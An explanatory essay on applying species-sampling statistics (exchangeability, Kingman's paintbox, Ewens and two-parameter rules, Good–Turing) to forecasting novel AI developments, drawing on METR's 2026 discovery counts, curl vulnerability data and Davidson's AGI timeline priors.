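# Can species-sampling models be applied to AI progress? Exchangeability, feedback and changes of regime

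## How species-sampling models estimate the chance of a new kind

Species-sampling models estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The name comes from ecology, where a naturalist who has caught a few hundred moths may want to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet in the collection. Statisticians have since applied the method to other subjects, including Shakespeare's vocabulary and the variety of molecules in a DNA sample.

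A forecaster of artificial intelligence (AI) can ask the same question. The forecaster has sorted a list of past AI developments into kinds and wants the probability that the next development will be of a kind not yet on the list. That probability is the *novelty probability*. Each entry on the list is an observation, and the whole list is the record. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, poses the question for a researcher, a funding agency or humanity at large, who in each period produces an idea, project or technology that may be truly new or may derive from something older. Nobody can assign a probability to a particular technology that nobody has thought of, but a forecaster can still assign one to the event that something new comes next.

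Species-sampling models estimate the chance of a new kind from the record alone, without a theory of what drives AI research, but they rely on an assumption about the record's order.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence of observations is *exchangeable* if its probability is the same in every order. Suppose a forecaster sorts developments into two kinds, game playing (G) and translation (T). If the forecaster treats the sequence as exchangeable, GGT, GTG and TGG are equally probable, because the probability depends only on how many times each kind appears.

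Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. If the observations were independent with known probabilities, past observations would not change the forecast of the next one. Under exchangeability they can change it considerably. For example, a long run of translation advances usually raises the probability of another, because it suggests that such advances are common. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes the forecaster's information and not the physical process. Their example is an urn with balls of two colours in an unknown proportion. Someone who draws from it may judge that the order of the draws is uninformative. Their probabilities are then the same as if the proportion had first been picked at random, although the urn's contents never changed.

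Schipper suggests informally that a judgement of exchangeability may be justified for research if every round of organising and funding it follows the same procedure. A known kind followed by a new one is then as likely as a new one followed by a known one. This condition is hard to meet in a field whose budgets and methods keep changing. A weaker judgement, *partial exchangeability*, assumes the symmetry only within groups of observations or among sequences that share some summary statistic.

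The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out what the full judgement commits a forecaster to. Take a fixed number t of kinds, all known in advance, and a sequence that could continue without end. De Finetti's theorem states that the sequence is exchangeable only if the forecaster's probabilities have a particular form. They must match those of someone who believes that each kind has a fixed long-run share, that the observations are independent draws with those shares, and that the shares themselves are uncertain. In symbols:

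$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n) = \int p_1^{n_1}\, p_2^{n_2} \cdots p_t^{n_t}\; d\mu(p_1, \ldots, p_t)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of one particular sequence of n observations. On the right, n₁, n₂ and so on are the number of times each kind appears in the sequence; p₁, p₂ and so on are possible long-run shares of each kind; and μ is the prior, a probability distribution over those shares. The integral averages over all the shares that the forecaster considers possible. The right-hand side does not depend on the order of the observations.

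With two kinds and a flat prior, under which every split between G and T is equally credible, the formula gives GGT, GTG and TGG a probability of 1/12 each. It also implies that, after n observations, the probability that the next is of a given kind is that kind's count plus one, divided by n + t. This is the rule of succession, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After GGT, the chance of another G is 3/5 and the chance of a T is 2/5. These add up to one because the rule divides all the probability among the t kinds on the original list, which leaves none for a new kind.

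### Unlisted kinds and Kingman's theorem

Even if t is very large, the forecaster still needs a name for every kind before seeing it. The forecaster also cannot treat infinitely many kinds alike, because they cannot all have the same positive probability.

Zabell's *Predicting the Unpredictable* explains a solution, based on work by the English mathematician J. F. C. Kingman, in which the forecaster assigns probabilities to patterns of repetition instead of to named outcomes. Zabell's example is a sequence of ten observations labelled 5, 2, 6, 1, 2, 3, 5, 1, 1, 2. Without the labels, we still know that observations 1 and 7 are of one kind, 2, 5 and 10 are of another, and 4, 8 and 9 are of a third, while 3 and 6 are each the only one of their kind. Mathematicians call such a grouping a partition. A forecaster who has no idea what the kinds will be can still judge how likely a given partition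 is.

The forecaster's probabilities are *partition exchangeable*, the direct counterpart of exchangeability for these patterns, if any two patterns with the same number of groups of each size are equally probable. Zabell's example has two groups of one, one group of two and two groups of three, so every other way of dividing the ten observations into groups of those sizes must have the same probability. A pattern's probability depends only on how many kinds appeared once, twice, three times and so on. Any exchangeable sequence of named kinds has this property once the names are removed.

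These "counts of counts" can carry information that a kind's own count does not. Alan Turing apparently noticed this first, during the Second World War, and Zabell illustrates it with a die known to favour one face, with the other five equally likely. Suppose face 1 comes up 20 times in 100 throws. If each of the other faces comes up 16 times, face 1 is probably the favoured one, and a sensible estimate of its probability is 0.20. If face 1 still comes up 20 times but another face comes up 40 times, face 1 is probably one of the five ordinary faces, and the estimate falls to 0.12.

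Kingman proved in 1978 what partition exchangeability amounts to, and his theorem does for unnamed kinds what de Finetti's does for named ones. There is again a set of long-run shares, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on, and again the forecaster is unsure what they are. The new element is that these shares may add up to less than one. The remainder is

$$p_0 = 1 - (p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + \cdots)$$

Mathematicians picture the process as drawing from a paintbox. Each draw gives the first colour with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on. With probability p₀ it gives a shade from a continuous range, where no shade comes up twice. Every partition exchangeable process is a mixture of such paintboxes, weighted by the forecaster's uncertainty about these probabilities. Pitman (1995), in *Exchangeable and partially exchangeable random partitions*, states the same result in terms of ties. Any such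 process can be produced by picking a probability distribution at random, drawing from it repeatedly, and grouping the draws that coincide.

The theorem implies that if the sequence goes on forever, every kind that appears does so either exactly once or infinitely often. The share p₀ belongs entirely to the kinds that appear once. For a given set of shares, the chance that the next observation is a new kind is therefore p₀ plus the shares of all the recurring kinds that have not yet appeared. As the record grows, the total share of those unseen recurring kinds shrinks towards zero, while p₀ stays the same.

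For AI developments, p₀ would represent one-off results with no successors. The claim about everything else is strong, because it rules out a line of work that flourishes for a decade and then ends.

### Rules for the next observation

Kingman's theorem determines the form of the probabilities but not how to spread belief over the possible shares. Each way of spreading it gives a different rule for predicting the next observation. Below, n is the number of observations in the record and k is the number of kinds among them.

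The oldest rule comes from the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who in 1838 proposed adding one more category to Laplace's rule, for "new species not yet observed". When no kinds are known at the start, the chance of a new kind is

**1/(n + 1)**

Zabell describes an urn that produces this rule. It starts with one black ball. Each ball drawn is put back along with another ball, which is the same colour if the drawn ball was coloured and a new colour if it was black. After n draws the urn holds n coloured balls and one black ball, so the chance that the next draw adds a new colour is 1/(n + 1). De Morgan offered no real justification for this number, and the rule amounts to assuming that a new kind always has the same weight as one past observation.

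The Ewens rule, named after the geneticist Warren Ewens, turns that weight into a number θ that the forecaster chooses:

**θ/(n + θ)**

Kingman supplied the justification that De Morgan lacked. He started with t kinds and a symmetric prior that gives each kind a small weight a, then let t grow without limit while a shrank, so that their product approached θ. In this limit, the probability of any particular kind tends to zero, but the distribution of the largest share, the second largest and so on converges to the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution. The Ewens rule follows from this distribution, and De Morgan's rule is the case θ = 1.

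The model's central assumption is that, for a fixed θ, the chance of a new kind depends only on the length of the record. Twenty observations all of one kind give the same chance as twenty observations all of different kinds. Many forecasters would find that hard to accept, because a field that has produced a new kind every time seems more likely to produce another.

The two-parameter rule, which Pitman and Zabell developed in the 1990s, removes this restriction. The chance of a new kind is

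**(θ + αk)/(n + θ)**

and the chance of a known kind that has appeared m times is (m − α)/(n + θ). In the urn, the black ball starts with weight θ, and each new colour enters with weight 1 − α while the remaining α goes to the black ball. Every discovery thus makes further discoveries somewhat more likely than they would otherwise be, though in the long run the novelty probability still declines. Pitman proved that the rule is exchangeable whenever α is at least 0 and less than 1 and θ is greater than −α. It also works for negative α if θ is a whole multiple of −α, and in that case the number of kinds is finite and known in advance.

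Zabell showed which assumptions lead to this rule and no other. Under them, the chance of a new kind can depend only on n and k, and the chance of a known kind only on n and that kind's own count. The die example shows that even these assumptions may be too restrictive.

The parameter α controls how fast new kinds keep arriving. In *Bayesian nonparametric inference for "species-sampling" problems*, Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet describe it as setting the weight of the tail, meaning how much of the total probability lies with rare kinds. With θ = 1, a forecaster should expect about 7.5 kinds in the first 1,000 observations if α = 0, and about 69 if α = 0.5.

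Both the Ewens rule and the two-parameter rule set p₀ to zero. A forecaster who uses either one assumes that every kind on the record would eventually recur, and cannot allow for the possibility that AI research steadily produces a small number of one-off results.

The Good–Turing estimate needs no such commitment. It comes from Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his assistant I. J. Good published it. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gives the chance that the next animal in a sample will belong to a new species as

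**(number of singletons)/n**

where a *singleton* is a kind that appears exactly once in the record. A short argument shows why this is reasonable. Imagine a record of n + 1 observations whose order carries no information, so that each observation is equally likely to have come last. The last one is new exactly when its kind appears nowhere else, which is to say when it is a singleton. Before any of the observations come in, the chance that the last will be new therefore equals the expected number of singletons among n + 1 observations, divided by n + 1. The forecaster does not know that expected number, and Good's formula puts the observed number of singletons in its place, with n for n + 1.

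The estimate assumes little beyond random sampling, and it requires no prior or view about the shares of the kinds. But it needs many singletons to be reliable, as Good points out, and it is a poor guide at the start of a record. After one observation it gives a novelty probability of 1, and after two observations of the same kind it gives 0. It is best treated as an estimate from a reasonably long record, not as a complete account of how beliefs should change from the first observation onwards.

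### The rules applied to an invented record

An invented record of 20 AI developments, the *running record*, illustrates how far the rules differ. The developments fall into 8 kinds, which appear 6, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times.

| Rule | Chance of a new kind | What it takes from the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan | 1/(n + 1) | n | 0.048 |
| Ewens, θ = 4.4 | θ/(n + θ) | n | 0.18 |
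| Two-parameter, α = 0.5, θ = 1 | (θ + αk)/(n + θ) | n and k | 0.238 |
| Good–Turing | singletons/n | n and the singletons | 0.20 |

De Morgan's answer is far below the others, and there is reason to distrust it. Under his rule, 20 observations should contain about 3.6 kinds on average, but the running record has 8, about three standard deviations more. His answer is low because his rule fixes θ at a value that doesn't fit the record. Raising θ to about 4.4 brings the expected number of kinds up to 8, and the Ewens rule then gives 0.18. The answer then does depend on k, but only through the choice of θ.

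The values α = 0.5 and θ = 1 in the two-parameter rule are illustrative, but they suit this record fairly well. With these values, the rule predicts 8.3 kinds on average in 20 observations, and the record has 8. In a long sequence that follows the rule, the proportion of kinds that are singletons approaches α, and in this record it is 4 out of 8. This is also why the two-parameter and Good–Turing answers are so close. When α equals that proportion, αk is the number of singletons, and the two formulas differ only by the θ in the numerator and denominator. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation that the chance is about one in five.

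The two estimates can differ when the counts change. Suppose the 20 observations had again fallen into 8 kinds, but with counts 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2. With the same α and θ, the two-parameter rule would still give 0.238, because n and k have not changed. The Good–Turing estimate would drop to zero, because there would be no singletons. Neither estimate seems right, since the recurrence of all eight kinds suggests that few others remain, but not that there are none. In practice a forecaster would re-estimate α, which would lower the two-parameter figure.

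These estimates are too uncertain to quote to three decimal places as forecasts. As a working approximation, Good treats the variance of a count of singletons as roughly equal to the count itself. Four singletons then have a standard deviation of about two, and the estimate of 0.20 has one of about 0.10. The two-parameter rule is also sensitive to the choice of θ. Changing θ from 1 to 5, with α still at 0.5, raises the answer from 0.238 to 0.36. Balocchi and colleagues prove that α can be learned from a long enough record, but that θ can't be learned from a record of any length. The influence of θ on the prediction fades as n grows, but it is still large with only 20 entries.

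Beliefs from outside the data can matter just as much. A forecaster convinced that there are only ten kinds of AI development might use the finite version of the rule with α = −1 and θ = 10. The chance that the next entry is one of the two missing kinds would then be 2/30, or about 0.07.

### A plausible rule that fits no exchangeable sequence

Given this much freedom, it may seem that a forecaster could write down any sensible formula. In 1973 the philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed one that looks at least as natural as those above. The chance of a new kind is

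**(k + δ/2)/(n + δ)**

where δ is a positive number that the forecaster chooses. With δ = 2 this becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule applied to the question "new or not?". Eight of the 20 entries in the running record were new when they arrived. Treating these as eight successes in 20 trials gives 9/22, or 0.41, about twice the Good–Turing figure.

The trouble appears after only three observations. Write A for the first kind to appear and B for the second, and compare the patterns AAB and ABA. Each has one kind that appears twice and one that appears once, so partition exchangeability requires them to be equally probable. Under Kuipers's rule with δ = 2:

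- **AAB:** after the first A, the chance of a known kind is 1/3. After AA, the chance of a new kind is 1/2. The pattern has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
- **ABA:** after the first A, the chance of a new kind is 2/3. After AB, the chance of a known kind is 1/4, which A and B share equally, so A has 1/8. The pattern has probability 2/3 × 1/8 = 1/12.

AAB is twice as probable as ABA for every value of δ, but the two-parameter rule with α = 0.5 and θ = 1 gives both patterns a probability of 1/8.

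The comparison is an instance of a general test from *Defining Predictive Probability Functions for Species Sampling Models* (Lee, Quintana and colleagues, 2013). A prediction rule fits some exchangeable sequence if and only if it meets two conditions. First, at every point in the record, the probability that the next two observations are of kind i and then kind j must equal the probability that they are of kind j and then kind i, even when one of the two kinds is new. Second, relabelling the kinds must leave the predictions unchanged, so a kind isn't given a higher probability merely because it appeared early.

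Many reasonable-looking rules are not exchangeable. A forecaster might think that popular lines of research attract more than their proportionate share of effort, and so weight each known kind by the square of its count while giving novelty a constant weight of 1. Then AAB has probability 1/10 and ABA has 1/6. Lee and colleagues prove that if the weight of a known kind depends only on its own count, and novelty has a constant weight, then an exchangeable rule must make the weight proportional to the count. The Ewens rule is the only one that
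 meets these conditions. De Morgan's proposal also fails to be exchangeable on one reading. Zabell notes that in 1845 De Morgan let the number of known kinds in his formula grow as new ones appeared, whereas the version with the urn keeps it fixed. With a growing number, AAB has probability 1/6 and ABA has 2/15.

The analogy with repeated trials fails in Kuipers's case because whether an entry counts as new depends on its position. The first entry is always new, and later ones have more predecessors to match, so the "new" and "not new" outcomes could not just as well have come in another order. The estimate of 0.41 is still not absurd. Schipper suggests that Kuipers may not have had sampling under similar circumstances in mind, and a forecaster could have reason to think that AI research is not like that either. But a forecaster who accepts Kuipers's rule cannot also claim that the order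 of the record carries no information.

Kuipers's rule also shows that a formula can ignore the order of past entries without making the sequence exchangeable. His novelty probability depends only on n and k, so shuffling the record would not change it. Fortini and Petrone state that an infinite sequence of observations of any type is exchangeable if and only if two conditions hold. Each prediction must be the same for every ordering of the past observations, and swapping the next two observations must never change their joint probability. Kuipers's rule meets the first condition but not the second.

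The requirement about the past applies to every exchangeable rule, whatever its formula or parameters. The two-parameter rule, for example, would give a new kind a probability of 0.238 whether the four singletons in the running record had been its first four entries, so that nothing new had appeared for some time, or its last four, so that each of the latest developments was of a new kind.

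## Choosing the observations and the clock

The rules above assume a finished list of observations, but a forecaster of AI first has to decide what counts as an observation. AI developments have no natural units, unlike moths, which arrive in a trap one at a time. A laboratory may release a model, a paper on its method and scores on thirty benchmarks in the same week, and the forecaster could count these as one observation or as 32.

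The decision affects the estimate. Suppose the six entries of the largest kind in the running record are all versions of one system, while every other entry is a different system. If the forecaster enters each system only once, the record has 15 observations, five of which are singletons, and the Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.33. Both estimates are valid, but 0.20 is the chance that the next release will be of a new kind, while 0.33 is the chance that the next system will be.

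The forecaster also needs a *clock*, the unit for counting or ordering observations. It could be calendar time, research effort, computing power or the number of attempts. Every formula so far uses the number of observations as the clock, and none uses the dates of the entries.

### Whether inventions arise in similar circumstances

Schipper's defence of partition exchangeability for inventions depends on who is making the judgement. Successful inventors will insist, with good reason, that the circumstances of their own discovery were unique. But a funding agency treats researchers and laboratories as similar, so it may have no grounds for distinguishing one place in the sequence of discoveries from another. Schipper adds that even inventors have a daily routine that only occasionally leads to a discovery.

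This fits the idea that exchangeability describes the forecaster's information. It also makes the defence weakest for people who know a lot about AI. A forecaster who knows that computing budgets have multiplied can't adopt the agency's viewpoint just by choosing to ignore that fact.

Schipper himself raises another objection, that the world may not be the same after a radical discovery. The two-parameter rule does not allow for this. With α = 0.5, a kind that appears six times in the running record is 5.5/3.5, or about 1.6, times as likely to come next as a kind that appears four times. If a new kind turns up instead, that ratio does not change, a property decision theorists call "reverse Bayesianism". But a discovery that made a whole line of research obsolete should change the ratio. Schipper grants that people may reasonably give up reverse Bayesianism when a discovery overturns their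 understanding of earlier ones, but he considers such cases outside the sampling problem.

The economist Ulrich Witt had earlier made a more basic complaint in *Propositions about novelty* (2009), which divides the creation of something new into two operations. A generative operation recombines existing elements, and an interpretative operation works out what the combination means. In his example, kiosks sell convenience goods, petrol stations sell petrol, and both stay open late. Swapping the goods between them is the generative operation, and recognising a petrol station with a shop as a possible business is the interpretative one.

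Novelty is minimal, on this account, when the forecaster knows in advance both the generative operation and what every outcome would mean. A lottery that draws six balls from 49 is an example. Witt puts Zabell's species-sampling model in the same class, because the only unknown beforehand is whether the next organism will add a species, and everyone already understands what either outcome would mean. Witt argues that when the meaning of the outcomes is unknown, the forecaster can't write down the set of possibilities over which to spread probability.

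Schipper replies that the forecaster never has to list the outcomes, because the model assigns probabilities only to patterns of repetition. He concedes the point about interpretation and calls the approach "a theory of the occurrences of novelty". Both seem partly right, because a novelty probability of 0.20 is coherent, but we can't infer from it what the new development will be or how much it will matter.

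Someone still has to decide whether each development belongs to a known kind or a new one. The calculations here take that classification as given, although a different one would change the counts.

### More observations in each year

AI developments arrive faster than they used to, but this doesn't by itself rule out exchangeability, which concerns the order of the observations and not the time between them. If the process speeds up but is otherwise unchanged, the sequence of kinds has the same probabilities as before.

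New kinds per year can behave differently. Suppose developments follow the Ewens rule with θ = 5, and there are 10 in the first year, 20 in the second, 40 in the third and 80 in the fourth. The chance that the i-th observation is of a new kind is 5/(5 + i − 1), and adding these chances over a year's observations gives the expected number of new kinds that year. This is 5/5 + 5/6 + … + 5/14, or about 5.8, in the first year and 5/15 + 5/16 + … + 5/34, or about 4.3, in the second. The table compares these figures with those from the two-parameter rule with the same θ and α = 0.5.

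| Year | Developments | New kinds, Ewens | Share that are new | New kinds, two-parameter | Share that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.8 | 58% | 7.6 | 76% |
| 2 | 20 | 4.3 | 22% | 9.4 | 47% |
| 3 | 40 | 3.8 | 10% | 12.6 | 32% |
| 4 | 80 | 3.6 | 5% | 17.4 | 22% |

Someone who counted new kinds by calendar year would report a slowdown in the Ewens case and a boom in the two-parameter case, even though neither process changed. If the number of developments kept doubling every year, the Ewens count would settle at 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5 new kinds a year, while the two-parameter count would eventually grow by about 41% a year. In both cases, the share of developments that are of a new kind keeps falling.

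The same distinction matters when turning a novelty probability into a forecast for next year. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the running record gives a probability of 0.238 that the next development is a new kind. If there are 10 developments next year, the expected number of new kinds is about 2.2, and the chance of at least one is 89%. If there are 40, the expected number is about 7.1. The species-sampling model doesn't supply the number of developments, so the forecaster has to predict that separately.

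### METR's counts of discoveries

Discoveries are usually counted by calendar year. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected many of these counts to see whether AI had sped up discovery as a whole. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) covers software security, mathematics and algorithm optimisation, and looks for a change of slope around January 2026.

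The change is sharpest in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could exploit. METR counted entries in public vulnerability lists, including those for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, and OpenSSL, an encryption library.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Entries in 2026 that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 18, plus 9 unverified |
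| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 26 |

In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. Mathematicians posted 377 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in January 2026 and 743 in July, though the number of papers is a poor measure of the number of discoveries. The rate of solutions to the problems that Paul Erdős left behind also seems to have risen. On several other well-known lists of open problems, METR found three problems that researchers had solved with the help of AI in 2026, and it calls this weak evidence.

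METR saw no clear acceleration in optimisation. It followed seven series, including the speed of training a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the best proved bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. The lack of clear acceleration surprised METR because researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple AI system had, at trivial cost, improved the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried.

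METR gives several caveats for these comparisons. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that mistakes remain despite its checks. People may have spent far more on looking for vulnerabilities than on other kinds of search. For example, Anthropic announced in April that it would donate up to $100 million of access to its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Some fields may look slow because laboratories keep their results confidential, or because poor data hide any acceleration.

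The dates in these records are especially unreliable. Microsoft publishes its vulnerabilities in batches, dated by when it fixed and disclosed them rather than when they were found. METR inferred the dates of the Erdős solutions from the years of papers cited on a website whose maintainer warns against using it for this purpose. A forecaster who uses such dates to order the discoveries may be studying the publishing schedule instead of the order in which the discoveries were made.

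The choice between two reasonable definitions of an observation can change the trend. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of reported vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10%. This gap may narrow, because exploitation can lag disclosure by months or years.

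### Attempts, successes and new kinds

The rise in vulnerabilities, like that in combinatorics papers and Erdős solutions, could reflect more searching, better searching or both. To separate these explanations, a forecaster would need to know how many attempts people made, how many failed, which software or problems they targeted, and how much computing power they used. More attempts with a steady success rate would fit an unchanged process running faster, while a rising success rate on comparable targets would mean that the process had changed.

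Such data are scarce, but partial data exist for curl. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *26th May 2026* that the project was receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024.

METR's count of 36 published vulnerabilities in under six months corresponds to about 75 a year, eight times the 2025 figure. If reports only doubled, the number of published vulnerabilities per report must have risen roughly fourfold. This rise is weak evidence of better searching, because 2025 was an unusual year. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *High-Quality Chaos* that a flood of junk submissions during 2025 and early 2026 led the project to close its bug bounty on 1 February. By April the share of reports that the project confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's summary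 of the same post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). If the share was similar in 2024, before the worst of the junk, most of the increase since then comes from a rise in the number of reports.

Counting reports is still not counting attempts, because people submit only what they think they have found. One batch of results from an AI scanner comes closer, since the number of findings is known. In Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the curl project confirmed five of the scanner's 45 findings as vulnerabilities, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Projects also define success differently. In an online comment reproduced in Willison's *28th August 2026* (2026), the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, said that about 75% of security reports contained something worth looking at. He also said that the project received over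 40 reports in a month, after about 20 in its first ten years. His 75% and curl's 15% measure different things, so comparing them would tell us little about who searches better.

None of these figures is a novelty probability. METR counts discoveries without sorting them into kinds, and the 36 vulnerabilities in curl could all be of familiar types. Discoveries per attempt can rise while new kinds per discovery fall, as would happen if cheap AI searches found thousands of examples of the same few mistakes.

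### What reaches the public record

Much of what people find never becomes a public entry. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an effort to find software vulnerabilities with AI, had produced more than 23,000 findings by the summer of 2026, but these led to only 126 published entries (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). A forecaster who counted findings would record more than 180 times as many observations from the project as one who counted entries. Some of the filtering is deliberate and sensible. For example, the research group Epoch AI (2026) analysed vulnerability reports from only 21 notable organisations, to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources.

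If the full sequence of developments is exchangeable, a constant publication filter leaves the published part exchangeable too. For example, laboratories might always publish half of their advances in translation and a tenth of their advances in chip design. An estimate from the published record then applies to the next *published* development, which may be what the forecaster wants anyway.

Exchangeability fails when the rule for recording observations changes. Stenberg (2026) explains that, from 26 October 2026, the curl project wants people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, and keeps only the more serious ones in its private tracker. In METR's count, 22 of the 36 vulnerabilities were low severity. A forecaster using only the private tracker would see low-severity reports disappear in late October and might conclude that the software had changed.

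Secrecy can also depend on novelty, because a laboratory has more reason to hide a method that nobody else has than one that everyone uses. If developers had kept two of the four singletons in the running record secret, the record would have 18 entries, and the Good–Turing estimate would be 2/18, or 0.11. METR thinks it is quite plausible that AI laboratories are finding more efficient algorithms at an increasing rate and keeping them secret.

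Such a method is recorded as new too late, when it finally appears in public. Witt mentions a much older case of something that was new only locally. In 1703 a Saxon ruler imprisoned the alchemist Johann Friedrich Boettger in the hope that he would make gold. Six years later Boettger instead invented a way to make white porcelain, which Chinese potters had known how to make since ancient times. The porcelain would therefore count as new in a record of European inventions but not in one covering the whole world.

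### Counting trials in years, effort or computing power

When nobody has counted the attempts, the resources spent on them can serve as a clock. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, tried three clocks in a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. The forecast concerns a single named event, so each trial either produces AGI or doesn't. Davidson treats the chance of success per trial as constant but unknown, which makes the trials exchangeable.

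He first applied Laplace's rule with each calendar year as a trial. The field began in 1956, so he counted 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But in 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If the trials were months instead of years, the ten-year figure would be 99%.

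Davidson solved this by choosing the probability for the first trial based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken. His central choice was 1/300 for a calendar year. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n). After 64 failures, that is 1/364, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 4%. Once the probability is tied to a fixed span of time, dividing the years into months makes almost no difference.

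Switching to a different resource changes the forecast. On the second clock, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years that have gone into AI so far. Davidson used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of effort that AGI would take. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for research in the United States, would get the same forecast as on the calendar clock. He assumed that AI research was growing faster, at about 11% a year.

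A year of 11% growth contains about two and a half times as many 1% steps as a year of 4.3% growth. The 64 failed years therefore count as 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. The forecast becomes 40/(300 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The probability only doubles because the faster clock adds past failures as well as future opportunities.

On the third clock, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. Davidson's central estimate was 15%, but it depended heavily on future spending. It was 11% if the most expensive training run by 2036 cost $100 million, and 20% if that run cost $100 billion. The estimate also drew on speculative comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Davidson gave the three clocks equal initial weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and got an overall estimate of about 8%, with a plausible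 range from 1% to 18%.

These clocks conflict unless every resource grows at a steady rate. If each 1% increase in computing power has the same chance of success, then a year in which computing power triples has a better chance than a year in which it grows by 10%, so the years are not exchangeable.

Davidson accepts that a constant chance of success is unrealistic on any clock. He argues that the results depend mainly on the inputs, and that the trials are just a convenient way to describe uncertainty about the total effort AGI will require. He also lists a weakness of the method, which is that it leaves out evidence about how close AI systems already are to AGI. Many people in 2026 will consider that evidence the most important.

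Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that if trials were counted from ancient times, a year of antiquity would have the same chance of producing AGI as a year today. Davidson handles such early starting dates by giving less weight to years with a smaller world population or slower economic growth, which amounts to another clock. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking* called the method useless, partly because AI research has no clear "first trial". The objection has some force, because the first-trial probability affects Davidson's answer more than any other input.

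More recent forecasters have kept computing power as a unit but tied it to measured abilities. The AI Futures Model predicts when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the model sets the effective computing power required for this using METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

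### Lists of record results

Many of the most accessible AI data are lists of state-of-the-art results, in which each entry beats the one before. Such a list cannot be exchangeable, because it is always in order of score. METR's series for matrix multiplication is an example. The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two large n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and mathematicians have lowered the best proved upper bound on the exponent from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.371339 in 2024. These bounds could not have appeared in reverse order, because 2.8074 would not have made the list after 2.3755. If 20 distinct scores were exchangeable, the chance that they would arrive in ascending order would be 1/20!, or about one in 2.4 billion billion.

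If the scores of n attempts are exchangeable and continuous, with no ties, the best score is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that the n-th attempt sets a record is 1/n. De Morgan's rule happens to give the same chance that the n-th observation is of a new kind, so the average counts are also the same, about 3.6 records in 20 attempts and 7.5 in 1,000.

This makes a steady flow of records hard to interpret. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds about 2.3 records, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 2.3. A list could therefore show the same number of new records in two successive years even if the second year had ten times as many attempts. The absence of acceleration in some of METR's optimisation series is compatible with either a large increase in effort or a real lack of progress, and it is hard to tell which without data on failed attempts. The 1/n rule is only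 a rough guide here, since competitors usually start from the current record and try to improve it.

Ignoring the scores and recording only the kind of method behind each record removes the obvious ordering but not the selection. Each method had to beat the previous record, so the test became stricter with every entry. Methods that had no chance of setting a record are missing altogether, however novel they were.

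A log of all attempts is better than a list of records. In the Stockfish series, a third party plays every development build 20,000 times against the same opponent, so builds that made the program weaker stay in the data. The scores still climb by around 50 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, because each build inherits most of its code from earlier ones. The full log shows that the average build improved, whereas a list of records would have climbed even if it hadn't.

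## Testing a record for exchangeability

Once a forecaster has chosen the observations and the clock, they can use the order of the entries to check whether exchangeability is plausible. The estimate won't reveal a problem, because exchangeable rules give the same estimate whatever order the entries are in.

### Expected novelty never rises

All exchangeable models have one consequence in common: on average, new kinds never become more likely as the record grows. Write X₁, X₂ and so on for the kinds of successive observations, and let qₙ be the probability, before the record begins, that observation n + 1 will be of a kind absent from the first n. Then

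$$q_{n+1} = P(X_{n+2} \notin \{X_1, \ldots, X_{n+1}\}) \le P(X_{n+2} \notin \{X_2, \ldots, X_{n+1}\}) = P(X_{n+1} \notin \{X_1, \ldots, X_n\}) = q_n$$

The inequality holds because an observation that matches none of its n + 1 predecessors also matches none of the last n. The equality after it holds because, under exchangeability, the probabilities for a run of n + 1 observations don't depend on where it starts. For the two-parameter rule with α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the sequence begins 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.547.

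The argument also applies partway through a record. Given the first n entries, observations n + 1 and n + 2 are equally likely to be of a kind absent from those n, but observation n + 2 must also differ in kind from observation n + 1 to count as new. A forecaster who uses an exchangeable rule today therefore cannot also expect the probability of seeing a new kind to be higher a year from now.

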